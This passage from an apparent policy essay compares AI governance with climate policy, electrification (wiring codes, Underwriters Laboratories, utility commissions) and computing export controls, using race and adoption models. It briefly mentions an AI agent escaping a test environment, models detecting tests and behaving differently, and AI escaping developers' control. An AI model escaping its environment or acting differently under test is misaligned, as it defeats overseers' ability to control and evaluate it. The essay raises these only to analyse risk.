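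Beliefs about the danger therefore matter more to the developer's decision than to a small emitter's, because the emitter bears only 1 per cent of the damage it causes, while the developer and its rival each bear the whole of *L*. Doubling the estimated damage from 200 to 400 changes the developer's decision but not the emitter's. The estimated chance of an accident matters just as much. A developer that expects an accident to cause a loss of 400 but thinks hurrying adds only a 5 per cent risk will hurry, because the expected loss of 20 is smaller than the expected gain of 30.

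This makes disagreement about the size of the loss dangerous. If one developer estimates the loss from an accident at 200 and the other at 400, the first hurries and exposes both to the accident. With more developers, it would be more likely that at least one hurries. If each of ten independently had a one-in-five chance of underestimating the danger enough to hurry, the chance that at least one did so would be 89 per cent.

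*L* covers only what the developers themselves would lose, so both would still hurry even if an accident caused a loss of 200 to each of them and 20,000 to everyone else. If people lost control of a superintelligence, the developers would suffer along with everyone else, and better evidence of that danger might slow them down. Fraud or mass unemployment would mostly harm other people, so for those harms a developer is in much the same position as a small emitter.

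The article in Resources argues that, without federal rules, no company has an incentive to slow down. That goes too far, because a company that fears harm to itself does have one. OpenAI says that after an agent escaped from a test environment, it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost". That disadvantage explains why Altman and Brockman want shared rules. A company may be willing to be careful if its rivals are too, but unwilling to do so alone.

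### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known model of an AI race. Each of *n* teams has a random level of skill, *c*, between 0 and a maximum *M*, and chooses any level of safety, *s*, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, and its AI is safe with probability *s*. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. Here *e* is the model's measure of enmity between teams.

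If no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses

*s* = *M*/(*ne*)

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With *M* = 1, two teams and total enmity (*e* = 1), safety is one half, so disaster is as likely as not. With five such teams the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With two teams that regard each other's victory as half as good as their own (*e* = 0.5), both choose full safety.

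Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that knowing more can make the race more dangerous. If every team can see the others' skill, the leading team sets its safety at its lead over the second team divided by *e*, so a team that knows its lead is small takes little caution. Two teams of random skill are on average a third of *M* apart, so with *M* = 1 and total enmity the average chance of disaster rises from a half to two-thirds. Pachocki admits that publishing OpenAI's perplexity scores gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, and this result suggests that such openness has a safety drawback as well as a commercial one. Evidence about the danger itself, however, would encourage caution, at least in the two-developer game above.

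Enmity matters in that game too. Suppose each developer values a rival's victory at 50, perhaps because the two have agreed to share profits. Hurrying still raises the chance of winning by 30 percentage points, but winning is now worth only 50 more than losing, so the expected gain falls from 30 to 15. Hurrying is worthwhile only if *L* is below 150. An agreement to share the benefits of AI could therefore reduce the danger even if it contained no safety rules.

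The two models differ over how bad a disaster can be. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, a team with total enmity loses no more from a disaster than from a rival's success, so it always has a reason to gamble when it is behind. In the two-developer game, a disaster can be much worse than losing, and if the developers believe this, caution is in their own interest. Whether developers have reason to be cautious therefore depends largely on whether the people in charge think a rival's victory would be as bad as a catastrophe. Some officials in Washington and Beijing may think so, but this is a much less plausible view for one American company to take of another.

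### Decades of warning and months of progress

Both games have only one round, but countries decide about emissions every year, and repetition makes cooperation easier. Suppose the 100 countries agree to keep cutting for as long as everyone does. A country that cheats gains 9 in the first year and loses 90 in every later year, because the others stop cutting. Their threat to stop is not wholly believable, since the other 99 would hurt themselves by carrying it out, but trade penalties can also deter cheating, with less harm to the countries that impose them.

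*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a blog post, treats this as the main difference between the two problems. It argues that the damage from overfishing or emissions eventually becomes visible and makes cheating less attractive, so conflicting interests become shared ones. The first developer of very powerful AI, however, might keep its lead permanently, so that nobody could punish it in a later round, and outsiders can hardly see how careful it is being. The post adds that a developer that loses control of its AI wins nothing, so if everyone came to believe that this was likely, they would no longer have a reason to race. The threshold of 300 in the two-developer game expresses the same idea numerically.

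The post is right about repetition if a single system decides the race. So far, though, the race has had many rounds, with a new leader every few months and most of the same companies still competing. As long as these companies expect another round, they can use it to reward one another's restraint.

Climate policy has also had a long time to develop. An observatory on Mauna Loa in Hawaii has measured carbon dioxide continuously since 1958, when the air contained about 315 parts per million. It now contains more than 420. Countries can misreport their emissions but can't change these measurements. Governments held the first World Climate Conference in 1979, adopted the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and reached the Paris Agreement in 2015, and over the same decades engineers made clean energy cheap.

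AI developers have published comparable figures only since November 2026, and those show a sudden acceleration. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, Toby Ord suspects that OpenAI's measurement method explains part of the acceleration, but Mowshowitz doubts it. Mowshowitz sees the slower decline before 2026 as further evidence that perplexity misses some improvements, since GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores despite almost three years of progress between them.

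One drawback of climate change's slow pace is that it weakens politicians' incentive to act. Much of the damage from today's emissions will fall on people who are too young to vote, so a politician who delays action may never face the consequences. If serious AI harms arrive within a few years, politicians who ignored the warnings may still be in office. But a year's delay in climate policy adds a small and roughly known amount of warming, while several generations of AI models may be released during a year's delay in AI policy.

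Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* connects this to a problem that David Collingridge described about half a century ago. A new technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify the effort. By the time the harms are clear, control is slow and expensive. Collingridge advised keeping decisions flexible or reversible instead of trying to predict everything. A company follows this advice when it releases a model gradually from its own servers, but not when it publishes the weights.

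### Adopting a technology while learning about its dangers

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, examines how fast an economy should adopt a new technology when nobody knows in advance whether it is open to disastrous misuse. In their model, many sectors choose between an old technology and the new one, which is more productive and improves faster. If the new technology is open to such misuse, a disaster will eventually reveal this and damage the sectors that have adopted it, some of which may be unable to switch back. As long as no disaster happens, people grow more confident that the technology is safe.

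A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows the reasoning. Let *m* be the probability that the technology is dangerous, starting at 20 per cent, and suppose that a dangerous technology produces a disaster at a rate of 0.2 a year. After *t* years without one, Bayes' rule gives

*m*(*t*) = 0.2e^(−0.2*t*) / (0.8 + 0.2e^(−0.2*t*))

which is about 10 per cent after four years and 3 per cent after ten. Say that each sector gains 1 a year from adopting the technology and loses *D* if there is a disaster. Adoption makes sense once the expected damage, 0.2 × *m* × *D* a year, is less than 1. A sector with *D* = 20, perhaps office correspondence, can adopt immediately. One with *D* = 50 should wait about four years, and one with *D* = 200, such as the control of a power grid, more than eleven.

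A private firm would not wait that long if most of the damage fell on others. If the grid operator expected to bear only a tenth of the 200, it would act as if *D* were 20 and adopt at once. Acemoglu and Lensman find that markets therefore adopt too fast, while the best policy is to adopt slowly at first and then faster. A single tax on all uses helps but is generally not enough, because a tax high enough to stop a risky use that earns a lot also stops safe uses that earn less.

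Their most surprising result is that faster growth in a technology's productivity is a reason to adopt it more slowly if the potential damage is large and grows in proportion to that productivity. Each improvement then also increases the damage from a disaster that people have not yet had time to rule out. This is an argument against adopting AI as fast as it improves. It is in tension with Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's finding that users of a general-purpose technology invest too little, though each can be true of different sectors. Carbon dioxide is a simpler case, since its externality is almost entirely harmful and nearly every emitter should cut emissions.

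The model's optimistic result depends on several assumptions that fit AI badly. In the model, people learn about a single technology that does not change, so every year without a disaster is evidence that it is safe. AI developers replace their systems every few months, and four years without a disaster from chatbots are only weak evidence about the safety of agents that can act without supervision. In the example above, if a new generation of systems reset the probability of danger to 20 per cent every year, the sector with *D* = 50 would never reach the point where adoption made sense.

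The model also depends on a disaster that people can recognise and survive. Grey and Segerie stress that nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe after it has happened. Slow harms are also a problem, because there may never be a moment when the danger becomes obvious.

Information may also fail to reach the regulator. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) that the companies that learn most about a technology often want to develop it further than the regulator would allow, so they have little incentive to report their beliefs honestly. An observatory can measure carbon dioxide without asking the oil companies, but an AI regulator has to get much of its evidence from the developers.

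The best path in the model is the one an authority with power over every sector would choose. A single country that adopts slowly gives up the benefits of adopting sooner, while other countries can learn from its caution or take its customers. The model is also about using a technology, and a rule on use would not stop a developer from training stronger AI systems for its own research.

### Where the climate comparison works best

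The comparison is strongest for harms that build up slowly and that no single actor causes. Grey and Segerie describe several such harms. People may lose the ability to tell true reports from false ones, or forget how to do the work they have handed over to machines. A few companies or governments may accumulate more and more power. AI systems could also lock in today's moral and political views before people can improve on them. All of this can happen without any model malfunctioning, and each user contributes only a little, as each driver does to greenhouse gas emissions.

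In a profession that trains its members on the job, each firm can save money by giving junior work to a model and still hire experienced people whom other firms have trained. If every firm does this, no firm trains beginners. A profession that loses 3 per cent of its members to retirement each year and hires no beginners shrinks by about a quarter in ten years, and it may then have too few people who can check what the models produce. The incentives are the same as in the emissions game, and the shortage of skills builds up year by year as carbon dioxide does. Both problems also produce lock-in, because a country can't quickly make up for a generation of surgeons or engineers it never trained, or replace power stations built to burn coal for forty years.

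Second Thoughts argues for the comparison on broader grounds. Many parties contribute to both problems, and each problem has a wide range of effects that come through one channel, either greenhouse gases or growing AI ability. Neither greenhouse gases nor AI ability has an obvious safe level. Each tenth of a degree of warming makes the climate somewhat worse, and each advance in AI may bring somewhat more spam, crime and unemployment. The exception is the point at which people could lose control of AI, but it can't serve as a target because nobody knows where it lies.

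*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security studies centre at Stanford, reaches a similar view through a nuclear analogy. It compares AI to nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities disrupts the weather and then harvests, rather than to the explosions themselves. In its account, the spread of disinformation and synthetic media has already begun to set off such chains of disruption.

Some lessons about uncertainty carry over from climate policy to AI. Resources cites economist Martin Weitzman's 2014 argument that a small chance of catastrophic warming can justify a strong climate policy even if the most likely outcome is moderate. The argument requires only a chance of catastrophe that isn't negligible, so it applies to AI even without a common unit of measurement. But it doesn't establish how much a government should spend or on what. The article also suggests preparing for job losses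 from AI the way coal regions should prepare for the end of coal, with wage insurance and training for growing industries. Officials can count jobs and wages, but they have no comparable statistic for whether people can still tell what is true. Even for jobs, economists still disagree about how many losses to attribute to AI.

Second Thoughts also predicts that AI safety will cost far less than rebuilding the world's energy system. That is plausible for testing and monitoring, but less so for a long delay, which would also postpone any benefits of AI in medicine and science. According to the post, safe AI is unlikely ever to become cheaper than unsafe AI, the way solar power became cheaper than coal. This is probably too pessimistic about safety that customers can see, since a bank will pay more for a model that doesn't leak its records. It is probably right about protections that mainly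 benefit strangers, such as stopping a model from helping someone attack another company's network. Developers have little commercial reason to pay for these, just as a factory has little commercial reason to filter its smoke.

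## Electricity as a precedent

Electric companies in the 1880s, like AI developers today, had little commercial reason to pay for the safety of strangers. Their wires hung over people who were not their customers, and in New York the companies resisted burying the wires for years. American insurers, engineers and officials still made electricity fairly safe without a treaty or a lasting ban, even while its use was growing fast. Electricity is also the standard example of a general-purpose technology whose economic gains came decades after its invention, so it is relevant to AI's benefits as well as its dangers.

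### From line shafts to a motor on every machine

In a typical American factory of the 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel turned shafts that ran under the ceiling of every floor, and the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks: every shaft turned all day, however few machines were in use; a single breakdown could stop the whole factory; and fire could spread through the holes in the floors where the belts ran.

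Electric motors probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. At first, owners put a large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way in 1895. The motor's power came from a dam upriver, but the work on the factory floor went on as before.

During the 1890s some factory owners adopted what engineers called group drive, dividing their machines into groups that each had its own motor and a short shaft. A manager could shut down one workshop while the others kept running, and factories typically saved 20 to 25 per cent of their coal. But fuel made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of production, so these savings cut total costs by less than 1 per cent.

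Unit drive, the last step, put a motor on each machine and did away with the shafts. It usually cost more to install. Each motor had to meet its own machine's peak demand, so the motors together often needed five to seven times the capacity of one motor driving the same machines. But managers could now arrange the machines in the order of the work. Clear ceilings left room for travelling cranes and skylights, buildings could be lighter, and a failed motor stopped only one machine.

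In 1901 the engineer Francis Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 to 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These manufacturers were early adopters and may have had the most to gain, but the increases they reported are far larger than any possible saving on coal. The superintendent of one locomotive works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power as the shafts.

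### Why the gains took until the 1920s

Electric motors provided under 5 per cent of the capacity for driving factory machinery in 1899, 25 per cent in 1909, 53 per cent in 1919 and 78 per cent in 1929. Productivity did not rise at the same pace. By Devine's figures, manufacturing output per hour grew by 1.3 per cent a year before 1919, by which time motors had already overtaken steam, and by 3.1 per cent a year from then until 1953. Growth was faster still in the 1920s. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) puts the trend at 1.5 per cent a year from 1899 to 1914 and 5.1 per cent from 1919 to 1929.

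Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, date the electricity era from 1894, when the median manufacturing industry got 1 per cent of its power from electricity, to 1929, when adoption levelled off. They don't insist on the 1 per cent threshold, but it lets them date the computer era the same way. On these dates, the surge in productivity began 25 years into the 35-year electricity era.

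Factory owners had good reasons to wait. A working steam plant was often too valuable to scrap, so unit drive spread largely through new buildings, and conditions for building were good in the 1920s. Toolmakers also had to redesign their machines around motors, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30 per cent of their range. Cheap power came late too. In 1909 factories generated their own electricity for 64 per cent of their motor capacity. By 1919 they bought electricity from utilities for 57 per cent of it, at prices that had fallen substantially in real terms.

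Economists use the term "complementary investment" for spending on the new equipment, skills and organisation that a user needs before a general-purpose technology pays off. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, adds new regulations and new forms of property to the list, and expects the whole change to take decades.

Electricity was probably not the only cause of the surge. More than a million European immigrants arrived each year in the decade before 1914, but the war and then new laws cut off the flow. Relative to prices, industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 per cent higher than a decade earlier, which gave employers a strong reason to use labour better. David and Wright think electrification and the change in the labour market reinforced each other. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups,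 which suggests a common cause. Industries that electrified more also tended to get more out of their capital. In Britain and Japan, too, manufacturing productivity grew faster as factories electrified.

The case that redesigned factories produced more is strong, but their share of the national surge is uncertain because other broad changes could also have contributed. The economist Richard Langlois, in a passage reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), gives more credit to America's tolerance for creative destruction, in which new firms and methods displace old ones. Across British industries in the 1930s, electricity use and labour productivity were at best moderately correlated.

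For AI, this history is a better guide to where gains will appear than to when. A company that adds a model to an otherwise unchanged office resembles the mill that replaced its steam engine with a motor. Small gains there don't rule out large ones after a redesign, but some technologies disappoint early and never improve. The history also shows that a country that adopts late can catch up. Britain built most of its national grid only between 1929 and 1933, yet by the end of the 1930s its factories used electric power about as widely as American ones.

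### Electrocutions, fires and a common code

After a blizzard in March 1888 brought down poles and live wires all over New York, newspapers demanded that the electric companies obey an existing law and bury their lines. One company threatened to leave the city instead. According to the City University of New York, the dispute continued until October 1889, when a lineman died on the wires above a busy street corner and his body hung there for more than an hour in front of thousands of people. History News Network recounts that the mayor ordered all high-voltage alternating-current arc lights shut off and told the companies to repair their wires. The courts stopped protecting the companies with injunctions. Over the next few years, the poles came down and thousands of wires went underground.

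New York did ban one use of electricity, but only locally and temporarily. The mayor could act because the wires were within the city's jurisdiction and everyone had seen what killed the man. Engineers also knew a remedy that let people keep their electric lights.

Fires did more to shape the national rules, because insurers had to pay for them. One group of insurers found that 23 of the 65 New England mills it covered had had electrical fires. Insurers began writing their own wiring rules, and by 1896 the country had five incompatible codes. *125 and Counting* (Earley, 2021) describes how 23 people from insurers, manufacturers, telegraph companies and the engineering professions met in New York that March to replace them. They combined the best rules from the five codes with German and English ones and sent a draft to 1,200 people for comment. The National Electrical Code appeared in 1897.

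The committee worried about fire, but its minutes show that it also feared very costly requirements would make the business stagnate, as members thought the Board of Trade's rules had done in London. Insurers had reason to agree, since without new buildings and wiring there would be no premiums.

The code had no legal force of its own, but insurers could make it a condition of cover, and cities and states later wrote it into their building laws. It worked because it set out what electricians should do, and inspectors could check the finished wiring against it. The committee could also add a rule whenever accidents revealed a new danger, and the code grew from 64 pages in the first edition to 901 in the 2020 edition.

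### A testing laboratory that insurers paid for

A wiring code does little good if the switches catch fire. In 1892 insurers considered refusing to cover the Chicago World's Fair, whose organisers were running miles of untried wiring through buildings made of plaster and jute. The insurers sent for William Merrill, a young electrical inspector from Boston. The organisers strengthened their fire precautions, and the insurers wrote the policies, partly because of Merrill's inspections. In 1894, with money from insurers and some manufacturers, Merrill founded the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). Most of what follows comes from UL's *Engineering Progress* (2016), an authorised history that takes a favourable view of the organisation.

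A manufacturer who wanted UL's approval submitted samples and paid for the tests, whether or not the product passed. In 1916 a test took a month on average, and about half of all products passed. Councils of outside experts with no business interest in the result reviewed the findings. From 1906 UL also issued labels for individual products, and its inspectors visited factories to check that the goods on sale matched the sample. By 1923 it was issuing 50 million labels a month.

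Insurance gave manufacturers a reason to accept all this. A faulty switch might burn down a building long after its maker had been paid, so the maker had little incentive to improve it. The insurer paid for the fire, so it cared which switches its customers bought. Insurers could also reward safer buildings, and many factories paid lower premiums after installing group drive because they no longer needed holes in the floors for belts.

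The tests could detect only the hazards they were designed to detect. UL's first official report, in March 1894, found that a type of asbestos paper was fireproof but did not insulate. Work of this kind by UL and other fire experts helped to make asbestos popular in homes and schools, and its fibres later proved deadly when inhaled. The fire tests were correct, but they could not reveal a disease that takes decades to appear. An AI certificate could fail in the same way if a chatbot passed every test for accuracy but, over many years, left its users less able to judge what is true.

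### Utility commissions and rural electrification

Codes and labels made electricity safer but did not settle what it should cost or who should get it. A second set of wires along the same street would have been wasteful, so the electric company usually had a local monopoly. Starting with Wisconsin and New York in 1907, states set up commissions to control these companies' prices. A commission typically let a company recover its costs and earn a fixed return on its plant. A company with $10 million of plant, a 6 per cent return and $2 million of yearly costs could collect $2.6 million a year. If it sold 52 million kilowatt-hours that year, the price would be 5 cents each.

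This worked reasonably well because the commission could inspect the plant and meter the product, and because the company could not move its wires elsewhere. It also suited the industry because, as David and Wright note, utilities largely escaped regulation by individual towns, which made it easier to raise money for regional networks. The system's weakness was that holding companies could control utilities in many states at once, beyond the reach of any single commission. Congress did not step in until 1935, after the largest of these companies had collapsed.

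AI fits this model badly for now. Several developers compete for the same customers, who can switch between them far more easily than a household could change its electric company. A commission would also struggle to set a fair price for a unit of AI output because, unlike kilowatt-hours, tokens from two different systems differ in value. The lesson about geography does apply, because a state regulator has limited power over a developer that serves the world from a few data centres.

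In the mid-1930s only about one American farm in ten had electricity from a power line, because companies could not profit from long lines to scattered customers. The Rural Electrification Administration, founded in 1935, lent money to farmers' cooperatives to build their own, and by the early 1950s about nine farms in ten had power. Officials could count the farms without a line and knew what a line would cost. Today a small firm can usually reach an AI model through an ordinary internet connection. It more often lacks the complementary investment, and officials cannot tell from a map which firms need to reorganise their work. Still, the programme shows that a government can regulate a dangerous technology while paying to spread it, a policy that would make little sense for warheads or carbon dioxide.

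### Insuring and certifying ordinary AI products

Some policy analysts now want insurers to do for AI what they did for wiring. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, proposes four policies to build a robust American market for AI insurance. Allen expects this market to speed up AI adoption, much as the insurers' inspections helped the World's Fair to open.

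The industry has mostly been moving the other way. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses that remove generative AI from American liability policies. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. A lawyer who handles insurance disputes told Jergler that more and more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the clauses. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November exclusions were also spreading through professional liability policies.

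Many other policies do not mention AI, which leaves claims open to dispute. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) cites a report that found the market split, with no clear standard. John Doyle, who heads the insurance broker Marsh, warned of "real confusion and uncertainty" if insurers adopt broad exclusions (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

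AI may be insurable despite insurers' exclusions. Insurers also considered withdrawing in 1892, and their reluctance helped improve inspections. AI's insurability depends on whether anyone can now do Merrill's job, and the prospects are fairly good for ordinary product harm. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about 800 Canadian dollars after the airline's chatbot gave wrong advice about fares. The mistake was easy to see, one customer bore the loss, and the airline was clearly responsible. If such cases are common, insurers can learn how often they happen and charge careless companies more.

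Testing AI is harder than testing switches was. A model's behaviour depends on the instructions, data and tools that a business gives it, so a laboratory would have to test the whole product, not only the model. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. But every copy of a set of weights is identical, so inspectors would not need to check for manufacturing defects, though they would need to keep up with updates. Some of UL's early tests took six months, and an AI developer may well replace a model in that time.

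Insurers can't simply reuse their computer security checks either. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) reports Erin Kenneally's claim that standard security controls did not help in 92 per cent of AI incidents. Kenneally has a commercial interest in the figure, since Kenneally's company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risk. But if the figure is even roughly right, a label for AI products needs its own tests.

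Shared models can also turn many small risks into one large one. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of losing $100,000. If the losses are independent, as they nearly were for fires in separate mills, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, or $10 million, and will almost never see more than 130. Premiums of $13 million a year would be enough. Now suppose all the firms use the same model, which has a 1 per cent chance a year of a fault that hits every one of them. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but the fault costs $1 billion when it comes, or about 77 years of premiums. Insurers could limit their losses by capping the total they would pay for any one model's failure, but customers would then lack full cover when many of them needed it at once.

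### Why the model breaks down for catastrophes

Insurers in the 1890s learned from frequent fires, but an insurer of AI catastrophes would have almost no past cases to learn from. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1 per cent a year, there would still be a 74 per cent chance of thirty years without one. If it were 0.1 per cent a year, the chance would be 97 per cent. After thirty years without a catastrophe, an insurer would therefore have little evidence of which risk it was covering, even though the higher risk should carry ten times the premium.

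The harm would also spread beyond one city. New York could protect its residents by burying its electric wires, whatever Chicago did, but no city could alone protect itself from a pathogen that someone had designed with a model's help, or from an AI system that had escaped its developer's control. The damage could exceed the combined assets of the developer and its insurers, and in the worst case no one would survive to claim compensation.

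Testing carries over to AI better than insurance does. Testers can check whether a model gives useful help with a biological weapon without waiting for an attack, just as Merrill's engineers set fire to roofing in the laboratory. Passing such a test is weaker evidence of safety than failing it is of danger, because users may later find abilities that the test missed. If nobody can price the risk, insurers have no reason to demand the test, so a government would probably have to require it.

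Private insurers also limited their cover for nuclear power, offering only $60 million for a reactor before Congress provided public money and capped liability in 1957. A similar cap could make AI developers easier to insure, but it would weaken their financial incentive to prevent the largest accidents.

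## Computing as a precedent

Merrill's engineers could test a switch before anyone installed it. Software makers also test their products, but they keep finding serious flaws for years after release and send fixes to the copies already in use. AI developers do much the same. Computing also resembles AI more than electricity does in its early dependence on public money, its low copying costs and its rapidly falling prices. In the 1990s, the US government also tried to keep fast computers and strong encryption from its rivals, which left a record of how such limits work in practice.

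### From public money to a mass market

The first electronic digital computers, Britain's Colossus and America's ENIAC, came out of the Allied war effort. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a briefing for Congress, describes how the US military went on to finance much of early computer science. The internet began as a way for university researchers on defence contracts to exchange data. American electric companies, by contrast, relied on private investors from the start. By the 1990s businesses and households bought most computers, so computer makers stood to lose large sales from any limit on exports.

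Software costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, whereas a power company has to generate more electricity for every new customer. AI resembles both, since model weights cost little to copy but every request takes compute.

Computers also became cheaper much faster than electricity did. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that the price of electricity, relative to consumer prices, fell by a factor of 10 over the twentieth century, while the price of computers of a given quality fell by a factor of 10,000 between 1960 and the end of the 1990s. They describe computer prices as falling at least 100 times faster, but prices fell by about 2 per cent a year for electricity and 21 per cent for computers, so the gap is nearer to tenfold. The electricity figure also leaves out improvements in motors.

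Yet computing spread more slowly and less evenly than electricity. Factories' use of electric power stopped accelerating by about 1905, eleven years into the electricity era, while computing accelerated until about 1997, 26 years after Intel's first microprocessor. By 1975 computers and software made up more than 5 per cent of the capital in the leading six of 62 industries, but some industries made little use of them until after 1985. The comparison with electricity is rough, because the electricity figures measure a share of horsepower and the computing figures a share of all capital. Households took up personal computers only about as fast as they had taken up electricity, which Jovanovic and Rousseau find puzzling given the fall in computer prices.

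One proposed explanation is that the falling price of computers gave buyers a reason to wait. Suppose a machine costs $1,000, saves its owner $200 a year and gets 21 per cent cheaper each year. A buyer who waits a year gives up $200 but pays $210 less, so waiting is slightly better. If the price fell by only 2 per cent, waiting would save just $20, so buying at once would be better. The other explanation is that people had to learn to use computers, while the main obstacle to rural electricity was the cost of the line.

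### The productivity paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow said that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American output per hour had grown by nearly 3 per cent a year from the late 1940s to 1973. It then grew about half as fast until the mid-1990s, while companies bought millions of computers. Computers probably did not cause the slowdown, which began more than a decade before the microprocessor according to Jovanovic and Rousseau's figures, but for a long time they did not end it.

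Growth returned to almost 3 per cent a year between about 1995 and 2004. Some of the gain came from computer and chip makers, and some from heavy users such as retailers, which had reorganised their stock and deliveries around computers. This fits the idea that computers needed complementary investment, as electric motors had.

*Reallocating innovative resources around growth bottlenecks* (Bresnahan and Yin, 2010) adds an explanation based on market power. Large companies had built their record-keeping around IBM's mainframes, which rivals could not easily displace, so progress slowed once IBM had little reason to change direction. Other firms sold smaller machines to users whom mainframes served badly. Those machines improved until they could compete for IBM's customers, and growth picked up again. Other firms can get around a dominant firm in this way only if some users want something quite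 different and will pay enough to support its development.

The paradox was only partly resolved, because productivity growth fell back after about 2005. In 2005, Jovanovic and Rousseau expected growth in the first half of the 21st century to be faster than in the 1950s and 1960s. Robert Gordon, whom they cite as a pessimist, thought computing did not measure up to electricity. Growth over the century's first two decades was closer to what Gordon's view implied.

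### Export limits on fast computers

Weapons laboratories use fast computers to simulate nuclear explosions, though the designers of the first atomic bombs had only slide rules. Simulations depend on data from real tests, but McLoughlin and Fergusson explain that a country with such data could use simulations to improve its warheads with fewer tests and so hide its progress.

Limiting exports was fairly simple while American and Japanese companies made almost all supercomputers, and in 1984 the two governments agreed to coordinate sales. US officials rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required a licence above a threshold. From 1996 the threshold depended on the country. For China, Russia, India and others that worried Washington, it also depended on the buyer, with a lower limit for military users until August 2000. The limits for civilian buyers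 in those countries rose as follows:

| Announced | Licence required above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in ten years, or about one doubling a year. By 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer was rated at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least thirty times the rating that had counted as high-performance in 1992.

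Officials based these limits more on the market than on the danger. In August 2000 they expected a machine rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, so they set the limit at 28,000. The law also required the president to report on every military use the new limit would allow. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, knew of 172 such uses. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), the president's report covered 22 of them and did not explain what any of them meant for American security.

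GAO objected mainly that the government licensed single machines when buyers could link many ordinary ones into a cluster. By 1999 engineers had built clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS from parts anyone could buy. That was two and a half times the limit of August 2000, and a research centre in India already had a cluster. Clusters were harder to run than to build, but scientists in China and India knew how. The MTOPS rating was also out of date, because it depended mostly on a processor's clock speed and ignored how quickly the processor could fetch data.

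Inspections did not make up for this. A Russian nuclear weapons laboratory obtained 16 IBM computers by evading the licence rules, and American officials negotiated for two years before Russia moved the machines to a commercial centre. China allowed no checks on delivered computers until 1998. By January 2002 the Commerce Department had a backlog of about 700 inspections, some of them for machines that were no longer fast enough to need a licence.

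The government sometimes raised the limits without good evidence that they were too strict. It based the 1996 increase on a Stanford study, but GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study lacked evidence for its claim that fast computers were uncontrollable. In 2002 the government raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, assuming that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would soon be common. IT World Canada's *GAO: Tighten U.S. supercomputer export restrictions* reports that only one of ten companies surveyed had such a system. In 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with a newer measure, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) again found the official reasoning incomplete. Clusters would have made the limits ineffective anyway, but officials also never established which military uses they most needed to prevent.

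### Export limits on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s it was largely the business of the National Security Agency (NSA), according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). American export law long treated most encryption as a weapon, and in the 1990s officials set export limits by key length in bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try.

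The browser company Netscape therefore offered 128-bit keys at home and 40-bit keys abroad, and many Americans used the weaker version because it was easier to get. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent under $250,000 on a machine that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours. At that speed, a 40-bit key would take about three seconds.

The government relaxed its export controls on encryption in stages. In late 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the arms export rules to the Commerce Department and eased the limits for banks and for products with "key recovery", which lets investigators obtain a copy of the key. In 1998 the government freed most 56-bit products from these controls and, as FindLaw's *Summary of Encryption Policy Update* explains, stopped asking their makers for key-recovery plans. In January 2000 new rules allowed exports with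 keys of any length after a technical review, except to a few countries the government accused of supporting terrorism. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) calls this a substantial change of policy that the industry regarded as a victory.

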